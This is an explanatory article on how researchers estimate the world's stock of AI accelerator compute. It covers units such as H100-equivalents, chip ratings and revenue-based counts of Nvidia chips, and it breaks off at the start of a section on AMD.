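# Estimating the world's stock of AI computing power and how much AI it can run

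## What the compute stock is and how it limits the amount of AI that can run

The compute stock is the combined rated speed of all the AI accelerators that exist at a given date. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre chip that specialises in arithmetic on large tables of numbers (matrices), which makes up most of the work of a modern AI model. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the largest seller, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Large AI systems run almost entirely on AI accelerators, so the size of the stock limits how much AI the world can run at once. Nobody publishes that size, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, chip prices, electricity use and factory output. They then use the estimate to judge how many people AI systems could serve or how much human work they could do.

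### Operations, speed and sales

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs 86,400 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. According to *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), a rough calculation by the research group AI Impacts, Google used 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days to train PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022. That is an average speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

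The word "stock" is used in two ways. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, calls a quantity of FLOP the stock and FLOP/s the flow. For people who count hardware, the stock is the total speed of all the machines, in FLOP/s, and the flow is the extra speed that chip makers deliver each quarter or year. Estimates of the hardware stock and flow can look alike because both are given in FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2023 estimate by Barnett that all the world's AI hardware could produce at most 10²² FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) arrives at roughly the same number for a single year's supply of new chips.

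When sales grow fast, recent purchases make up most of the stock. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, found that quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. At a steady 2.5-fold growth, the latest year's sales would make up 60% of everything ever sold, and the latest two years' sales 84%. The stock would be about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* pointed out that, for a given level of sales this year, faster past growth implies a smaller stock, because the earlier years contributed less.

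Companies divide their chips among training, research and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on data. Research covers the many experiments that precede a final training run. Inference is running the finished model for users, and the chips available for it limit how much AI can run at one time.

A chip runs below its rated speed on any kind of work. The maker's rating is the speed the chip would reach if its arithmetic units never waited, but in practice they wait for data from memory and from neighbouring chips. The fraction of the rated speed that a chip achieves in real work is its utilisation.

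### Why researchers estimate the total

The world's AI chips can't be counted directly, because that would require sales figures from every maker or an inventory from every owner, and neither exists. Makers report revenue far more readily than the number of chips they sell. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has made. Epoch AI describes Nvidia as the most informative of the chip companies, but Nvidia has given only partial totals. Those totals, as of October 2025, were 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China.

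OpenAI is the only frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) that has directly published its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI gave the figure as electrical power (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), so analysts have to estimate the number of chips from the wattage. They also risk counting many chips twice if they add what each lab uses to what each cloud company owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies.

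Researchers have tried adding up the computing power of known sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems but captured only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Such lists give a useful lower bound, but they cannot replace an estimate of the total, which is needed to work out what share a list covers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* got its 10–20% figure by comparing its own sum with estimates of chip production and sales.

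### The estimate as one formula

The chain from hardware to running AI takes one line:

amount of AI running = chips × speed per chip × share operational × share given to inference × utilisation ÷ computation needed per unit of AI work

The compute stock is "chips", the number of accelerators in existence, multiplied by "speed per chip", the rated speed of each in FLOP/s. Because chip models differ widely in speed, analysts do this calculation for each model and add the results. They usually express the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), which count every chip as a multiple of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

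The operational share excludes delivered chips that are not yet installed, powered and in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e, of which 16 or 12 million were in operation, depending on the assumed delay between sale and use. The inference share then excludes compute used for training and research. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025.

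Multiplying a chip's rated speed by its utilisation gives the speed it achieves. AI Impacts left utilisation out of its 2023 estimate. In December 2024, the group added a note that its figures probably described maximum performance and that it had not considered typical performance.

The last term is the number of operations a model uses for one unit of work, which the analyst can define as, for example, a written word, an answered question or an hour of programming. This number varies enormously. *GATE* uses recognising printed characters as its example of an early automated task, and estimates that a program reading 20 characters a second would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in a year, which is roughly a million operations per character. The hypothetical model in the example below uses a million times as many for each token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, which is on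 average a little shorter than an English word.

Every number in this table is made up, for ease of arithmetic.

| Factor | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 million | 10 million chips |
| Speed per chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP/s |
| Share operational | 80% | 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Share given to inference | 50% | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 25% | 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Computation per token | 10¹² FLOP | 10⁹ tokens per second |

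In this imaginary world, AI systems could produce a billion tokens a second, enough to run 10 million copies of the model at once if each wrote 100 tokens a second. Together, the three deductions left users with only a tenth of the rated speed, even though none of them was extreme.

The factors are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales reach about 1.5 times above and below the central estimate. Suppose all six factors were that uncertain. If they all erred by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. If the errors were independent and roughly lognormal (symmetrical in ratio), they would partly cancel, and the result's 90% interval would reach about 2.7 times above and below its centre. The truth may well lie between these cases, because some factors move together. For instance,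 switching to a different model changes both the computation per token and the utilisation.

### What kind of limit this is

The result is an upper limit on how much AI can run on one date, with one model (or mix of models) and one level of efficiency. It does not forecast how much AI people will use, because chips can stand idle when customers are few or prices are high. Unused capacity cannot be saved for later.

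The amount of AI that a given stock of hardware can run depends heavily on the model and the workload, as an old calculation by AI Impacts illustrates. The group asked how many minds as efficient as human ones all the world's computers could have run at the end of 2015, when it estimated that they could perform between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Using the median of the estimates it knew of for the brain's computation, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the answer was 200 to 1,500 minds. Using the lowest estimate, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the larger hardware figure allowed about 50 million. Uncertainty about the hardware changed the result by less than a factor of eight, while the choice of brain estimate changed it by a factor of more than 30,000. Analysts know far more about how much computation a particular language model needs than about how much the brain performs, but a count of "AI workers" still means little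 unless its author names the model and the task.

Efficiency gains also increase the amount of AI that existing hardware can run. Better software can raise utilisation, and a redesigned model can do the same work with fewer operations. In November 2026 Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. An estimate of the 2026 limit based on 2025 efficiency would be too low, even with the right number of chips.

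Owners can change the allocation too. A lab that postponed a training run could give those chips to its users the same day, but this would delay its next model. People often overstate a ceiling by assuming that all hardware is available for any purpose. *GATE* starts from estimates of the world's total of around 10²⁹ FLOP a year, cuts them tenfold because in practice not all of that hardware could go to AI training, and then allows another factor of ten either way.

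*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses electricity supply to put a limit on how far the stock of AI chips could grow, rather than to estimate how many are running now. If 1% of the world's electricity went to AI chips that draw 700 watts each, and energy efficiency did not improve, their total speed could not exceed about 10²³ FLOP/s. This figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because it leaves out cooling and other overheads, and the assumption that efficiency would not improve is a strong one.

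### How the counting developed

Early estimates counted computers of every kind. Hilbert and López (2012) surveyed 60 categories of technology and concluded that the world's computers could carry out about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007. Vipul Naik extended their series in 2014 and reached 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts rejected that range because even the low end would have cost about 13% of gross world product every year. It based its own range for 2015 on yearly hardware spending and the price of the cheapest chips, and has since marked that page as out of date. In April 2023 AI Impacts estimated the capacity of GPUs and TPUs alone at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. For each year, it multiplied the size of the GPU market by the computing speed a dollar bought and by the proportion of chips still working, then added a small allowance for Google's TPUs. Epoch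 AI's estimate of February 2025 covered only Nvidia. Its quarterly table adds up to about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the end of 2024, or about 4 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with the Hopper generation contributing 77%. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a database of five makers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e.

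These figures are not directly comparable. For early 2023, Epoch AI's Nvidia table gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a quarter of AI Impacts' estimate for the same period. Much of the gap probably arises because the market reports AI Impacts used appear to include graphics processors in consumer devices, which Epoch AI excludes. The increase from 4 million to 15 million H100e also comes partly from counting more vendors. Epoch AI attributes just over 60% of the multi-vendor total to Nvidia, or more than 9 million H100e, so the Nvidia total has slightly more than doubled since the end of 2024.

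## Choosing a common unit and deciding which chips count

Chip speeds vary widely: one Nvidia B200 can do as many operations per second as 11 of Google's TPU v5e chips. To convert a chip model into H100-equivalents, analysts use this ratio:

H100e per chip = the chip's rated 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's rated 8-bit speed

The H100's 8-bit rating is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, is rated at 0.624 × 10¹⁵, so each A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and a million of them as about 315,000. Deciding which of a maker's several ratings to use is harder than doing this division.

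### Number formats and ratings

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible bit patterns, an 8-bit format has 256 and a 4-bit format has 16. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and take less time to move, so halving the length usually lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. The H100 is rated at about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Shorter formats also add rounding error, which can make a model less accurate. Developers reduce this error by keeping sensitive parts of a model in a longer format and, with 4-bit numbers, by storing a shared scale factor for each small block of values.

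Some 8-bit formats hold whole numbers (INT8) and others hold floating-point numbers (FP8). Whole-number arithmetic is not floating-point, so chipmakers rate it in "operations" rather than FLOP. Hardware estimates treat the two units alike. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so its 8-bit rating is for INT8.

Nvidia and some other makers also publish "sparse" ratings, which are double the "dense" ones. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero if at least two in every four neighbouring numbers in a model are zero, and the sparse rating counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Developers rarely prune large models to fit this pattern, so the dense rating is the better guide. The H100's sparse 16-bit rating equals its dense 8-bit rating, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

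Epoch AI uses the highest dense rating that a chip offers at 8 bits or wider. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that it chose 8 bits because developers now use 8-bit formats widely for inference, and major labs use them for training too. The choice seldom affects the ratio between two chips, since most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. Google's older TPU v4 is an exception. Its rating is 0.275 × 10¹⁵ at both 8 and 16 bits, so it would count as 0.28 H100e at 16 bits but only 0.14 at 8 bits.

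Epoch AI's rule also leaves out 4-bit speed. Nvidia's B300, one of the newest chips, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 in the version sold as part of a GB300 system. The H100 has no 4-bit mode.

### What each chip is worth

The table lists dense ratings at 8 bits, with rounded memory figures. The last column shows each chip's memory bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data between its memory and arithmetic units) divided by the H100's.

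| Chip | Rated speed (10¹² operations/s) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 192 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
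| Google TPU v5e | 394 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.3 | 192 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 96 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | 128 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 | 80 | uncertain | uncertain |

The B200 and B300 figures are for chips sold on their own or in small servers. Most buyers get them in GB200 and GB300 systems, where each chip is rated about 10% higher and counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI uses these higher ratings for its Nvidia totals.

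The figures for the two Chinese chips are the least certain. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes the rating is about double the 16-bit one. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, it would count as 0.4 H100e. For the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI relies on a press report of its INT8 speed, which gives 0.26 H100e. Based on a 16-bit figure from a slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder, the chip would count as 0.35 H100e. Using the higher value would barely change the world total, because Cambricon has sold far fewer chips than Nvidia or Google, but it would raise any estimate of Cambricon's own output by about a third.

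### Converting a total back into FLOP/s

Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to:

20 million × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²² operations per second at 8 bits

20 million × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits

The total FLOP/s for the same hardware can differ by a factor of two depending on the number format, and by another factor of two depending on whether the total uses sparse ratings, so a total is ambiguous without both details.

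Comparisons over time can also go wrong if they mix 16-bit and 8-bit ratings. Epoch AI's Nvidia-only total for the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for about 4 million H100e. That is just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, which is the 16-bit rating. Epoch AI gave its January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100e in terms of 8-bit operations, which comes to about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The FLOP/s figure therefore rose nearly eightfold, while the number of H100e rose less than fourfold.

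### Why equal H100e can do unequal work

Two sets of chips with the same H100e total can have very different capabilities. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, despite having 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI says its conversions are approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. During inference, a chip generating text one token at a time often spends longer fetching the model's numbers from memory than calculating with them.

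The two measures differ widely for the H20. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market, keeping its arithmetic speed within American export limits but giving it more memory bandwidth than an H100. One TPU v6e counts for about six H20s in H100e, but has less than half the bandwidth of a single H20. Analysts cited by Epoch AI thought that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. These chips added only 150,000 H100e to the total, but as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s. An estimate of China's ability to serve AI models would be much too low if it used arithmetic speed alone.

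Bandwidth has its own weaknesses as a unit. It is a poor guide to how fast a chip will train a model or handle the stage of inference in which a model reads its input. It also leaves out memory size, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once, and the speed of the links between chips. Large models are spread over many chips, so slow links can delay the whole group.

### Other units

American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts for the length of the number format:

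TPP = rated speed in 10¹² operations per second × bits per number

The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8). Any chip that doubles its speed when the number of bits is halved will likewise have the same TPP in both formats. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that the H100 and H200 exceeded the export thresholds by almost ten times. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368.

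Some forecasters define H100e by TPP instead of 8-bit speed. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) counts 15,800 TPP as one H100e, but he uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research assistants a company could run. The TPP and 8-bit definitions give nearly the same answer for most chips. They differ for the GB300, which counts as 3.8 H100e by TPP but 2.5 by Epoch AI's rule, because its TPP is highest at 4 bits.

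Epoch AI tracks prices with a closely related unit, bit-operations per second. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. One H100 provides about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, so the average price of an H100e fell from roughly $28,000 to $11,000.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an Inference Performance Index that, unlike these units, combines arithmetic, memory and communication. It estimates how many requests a chip could handle at the same time while running AI agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, each request involves 262,000 tokens of earlier text, already processed and stored, and about 1,000 new ones. This workload favours chips with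 large, fast memory and good links to other chips.

By this index, Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200, B300 and their system versions) provided 73% of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026, but only 50% of its total 8-bit speed. So although the H100e is meant to make chips interchangeable, an H100e of Blackwell chips could do about 2.7 times as much of this work as an H100e of the other chips in the stock.

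However, the index models what the hardware could do and doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Comparisons between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but one test on one chip can't show whether they all do.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by timing real systems. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, released one in August 2026 that uses recorded traffic from coding agents and runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. Another, AA-AgentPerf, counts how many coding agents a system can support while answering each one quickly enough. NVIDIA reported that a GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 on this benchmark. "Up to" means this is the most favourable case, which NVIDIA, as the seller, chose to publicise.

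The advantage of a GB300 over an H200 therefore depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 |
| 8-bit speed (H100e) | 2.5 |
| TPP | 3.8 |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 |
| Coding agents per megawatt (NVIDIA) | up to 20 |

Measured performance would be the best basis for estimating how much AI the stock can run, but measurements don't exist for the whole stock. The chips that SemiAnalysis listed at its August launch all came from Nvidia and AMD. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google did not submit results to version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard test. Results also change when someone improves the software or switches to a different model, so a total based on them could rise without anyone installing a chip. Rated speeds are cruder, but they stay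 fixed and are available for nearly every chip. This makes them more practical for a worldwide count, as long as anyone using the count to estimate inference adjusts separately for memory.

### Which chips to leave out

Epoch AI counts dedicated data-centre accelerators. It excludes gaming GPUs, professional graphics cards, the chips in self-driving cars, and the ordinary processors (CPUs) in phones, laptops and servers. It also omits data-centre chips from some smaller makers. Dean instead requires a chip to have a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The A100 just qualifies. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude the H20 and the TPU v5e, both of which Epoch AI counts, although Dean does include Google's TPUs in his overall totals.

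Gaming GPUs are the hardest category to exclude, because they do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips and exist in huge numbers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts GPU production before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 at close to 100 million a year, mostly for video games. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, as 0.21 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 0.21 H100e.

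A year's output would be 21 million H100e if all 100 million GPUs were that fast, about as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but the true figure is far lower because few gamers own a top card and most of those GPUs were older designs. If the average were a tenth as fast, which is only a guess, a year's output would be about 2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that makers sold more than 10 million H100e of AI chips in 2025, so counting gaming hardware could add perhaps a fifth to a year's total on paper.

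Very little of the computing power in gaming cards could run a large model. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 1,000 GB at 8 bits. Holding it would take four B300s or 32 RTX 5090s, and the 5090s would have no room left for users' data. Cards in different homes would also have to exchange data over internet connections thousands of times slower than the links inside an Nvidia rack. Gaming cards can run small models that fit on one machine, so an estimate of how many people could run AI at home would need to include them.

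The argument for excluding phones, cars and CPUs is based on revenue and on how well the chips suit AI. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, compared with about $800 billion for all the world's semiconductors, including memory and many other chips that do little or no AI arithmetic. CPUs are also much worse than GPUs at doing many calculations in parallel. Epoch AI concludes that consumer devices "do not seem very significant" as a group. It bases this conclusion on revenue, and nobody appears to have added up the devices' computing speed.

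Counting consumer graphics processors would raise older totals by a larger percentage than recent ones. Data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, but their share was much smaller before the AI boom. Including consumer chips, as AI Impacts appears to have done in 2023, would therefore make the stock appear to have grown more slowly.

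## Counting Nvidia and AMD chips from sales revenue

Nvidia and AMD report revenue every quarter, and journalists and analysts report what buyers pay. An analyst can estimate the count from these:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average revenue per chip

The companies' accounts don't list revenue by chip model, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue and subtracts networking equipment, software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models and divides each model's revenue by its price to estimate the number sold.

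### From data-centre revenue to revenue per model

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into "compute" and "networking", which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips.

| Nvidia fiscal period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Feb 2022 – Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2024 (Feb 2023 – Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
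| 2025 (Feb 2024 – Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters (Feb – Oct 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Compute revenue still includes software and Nvidia's own cloud service. These brought in about $2 billion in 2024, when compute revenue was roughly $100 billion, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of compute revenue.

Dividing hardware revenue among chip models takes more judgement. Nvidia's executives describe the mix when they present quarterly results, but they don't always give figures. They reported that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of sales, and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. In 2023, however, they said only that A100 revenue was declining. Epoch AI fills the gaps with its own estimates.

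It also assumes that Nvidia sold no L40s, a cheaper data-centre GPU, although one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. It counts H200s together with H100s, which does not affect a total in H100e. For a separate estimate of memory bandwidth, Epoch AI had to model the switch from H100s to H200s, using a curve fitted to six public data points.

### What Nvidia receives for each chip

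Reported prices vary widely, partly because some describe a chip on its own and others a share of a complete server. For the H100, CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. Six months later, SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Epoch AI settled on these ranges:

| Chip | Period | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
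| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The price used to convert revenue into a chip count has to cover the same parts as the revenue. When Nvidia sells a complete server, its compute revenue includes the casing, processors and other parts as well as the GPUs, so dividing by the price of a bare chip gives too high a count. One cost breakdown put the price of an eight-GPU H100 server about 38% above the price of its GPUs. The error across all sales is much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. If Nvidia's own servers brought in 20% of its data-centre revenue, as one 2023 article estimated, the extra parts made up about 5 or 6% of total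 data-centre revenue. Epoch AI allows for this by widening its price ranges.

Most buyers get Blackwell chips in NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs and cost $3.2–3.5 million according to SemiAnalysis, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. The rack price includes networking, which the analyst has already removed from the revenue, so dividing by the full price would undercount the chips. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter, which Epoch AI treats as a rough upper bound on its share of a rack's price. Subtracting 18% leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's own estimate from the evidence was $35,000–40,000, which it widened to $33,000–42,000. For the GB300 it added 10–20%, mostly because of that chip's larger memory.

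### Fiscal 2025 worked through

Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025 was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that came from hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. The H20, the cut-down model for China, brought in about 13% of hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion. Blackwell brought in $11 billion, almost all in the last quarter. That leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Revenue | Chips at the lowest price | Chips at the central price | Chips at the highest price |
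|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | 3.01 million | 2.67 million | 2.35 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | 1.29 million | 1.06 million | 0.86 million |
| GB200 | $11.0 billion | 0.33 million | 0.30 million | 0.26 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | 4.63 million | 4.03 million | 3.47 million |

The central price is the geometric mean of each range, which is about $28,200 for the H100 and H200, $12,200 for the H20 and $37,200 for the GB200. The result is close to the full model's. For calendar 2024, which covers almost the same months, Epoch AI estimates 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s.

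At the central prices, the year's sales come to about 3.6 million H100e. The H20 makes up 26% of the chips but only 4% of the computing power, while Blackwell makes up 7% of the chips and 21% of the computing power. Treating the H20's $12.9 billion in revenue as H100 revenue would overstate the year's total by about 300,000 H100e, or 8%. The China-only H800, which Nvidia sold until the United States banned it in October 2023, doesn't cause this problem because it has the same rated speed as the H100 and cost about the same.

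The split of revenue between chip generations also affects the estimate, because a dollar spent on a GB200 bought nearly twice as much rated speed as a dollar spent on an H100. If $5 billion of the revenue attributed to the H100 and H200 actually came from Blackwell, the estimated number of chips would fall by about 40,000, but their combined computing power would rise by about 160,000 H100e.

Sales can also be assigned to the wrong period because Nvidia's fiscal year doesn't match the calendar year. Its fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so treating it as calendar 2025 would date nearly all of that year's sales a year too late. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. When sales are rising, this dates some of them slightly too early.

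The last row of such a dataset can also mislead if it covers only part of a quarter. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, B300 sales appear to fall from 541,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to 180,000 in the fourth, but only because the accounts available at the time ended on 26 October. If sales had continued at the same daily rate, the full fourth quarter would have come to more than 600,000.

A count based on revenue also leaves out chips that have been made but not yet sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate study of chip components adjusts for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because unsold chips have already used memory and factory capacity.

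### Turning price ranges into a 90% interval

The lowest and highest totals in the worked example assume that every price is at the same end of its range. Monte Carlo simulation also covers the combinations in between. Each run picks a random value for every uncertain input, such as the price of each chip and its share of revenue, from distributions the analyst has chosen, then calculates the number of chips. After thousands of runs, the analyst discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the results, and the remaining range is the 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its Nvidia, AMD and TPU models all draw prices from lognormal distributions.

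Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval from 676,000 to 930,000, or about 17% either way. The price range alone would give about 13% either way, so most of the extra width presumably comes from uncertainty about the revenue split.

Adding up several quarters also requires an assumption about how their errors are related. Epoch AI's central estimates for the four quarters of 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The interval for the year would run from about 2.5 to 2.9 million if the quarterly errors were independent, and from 2.3 to 3.1 million if they all went in the same direction. The wider interval is probably closer to the truth, because all four estimates rely on the same price reports. If those reports are too high for one quarter, they are probably too high for the others.

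Errors in dividing revenue among chip models, by contrast, partly cancel in the total number of chips, because revenue wrongly assigned to one model has to come from another. They cancel less in H100e, as the $5 billion example showed.

A simulation reflects only the uncertainty in its inputs. If a price range is too high or too low, running the simulation more times won't correct it, so the range must be checked against outside evidence.

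### Comparing the model with Nvidia's own totals

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provided that evidence in late 2025. He said that by October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, worth $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China in both cases. The Blackwell figure needs halving because each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU, according to small print on his slide. Under the usual definition, Nvidia had shipped 3 million. Using 6 million instead would overstate the total by about 7.5 million H100e. The slide applied the same rule to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so future Rubin totals may need halving too.

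| Generation (excluding China-only models) | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

The two errors partly offset each other. In H100e, the model's total is about 7% below the one that Nvidia's figures imply.

Rounding could account for the whole Hopper difference, but the revenue figures agree less closely. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, compared with Huang's $100 billion. Some of the excess may be revenue from server parts, software or L40s, though Epoch AI doubts that L40 sales came close to $20 billion. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 and Blackwell.

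The agreement on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's disclosure when setting its price assumptions. Epoch AI reports that in January 2026 it found a bug that had made its Nvidia model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to its earlier value.

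The model does worse on Blackwell, which is a better test. It estimates 2.54 million packages, or about 5.1 million dies, while Nvidia's figure is 6 million dies, or 3 million packages. That gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Even if sales in every quarter were at the 95th percentile of Epoch AI's estimates, B200 and B300 sales would total 2.97 million packages, still just short of Nvidia's figure. The intervals for Blackwell were therefore probably too narrow or centred too low.

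Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. This could explain only part of the 460,000-chip Blackwell shortfall, because the model's 300,000 extra Hopper chips represent about $8 billion, enough for roughly 200,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI also suggests that its Blackwell prices are too high. The average price implied by the model is about $39,000 per chip. At about $33,000, the bottom of the GB200 range, the same revenue would yield 3 million chips. Sales of cheaper versions, such as the B100 and the standalone B200, would lower the average, so lower prices seem to explain more of the gap. The cheaper versions are also slower, so correcting for them would raise the total computing power by a smaller percentage than the number of chips.

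### AMD's mostly undisclosed split

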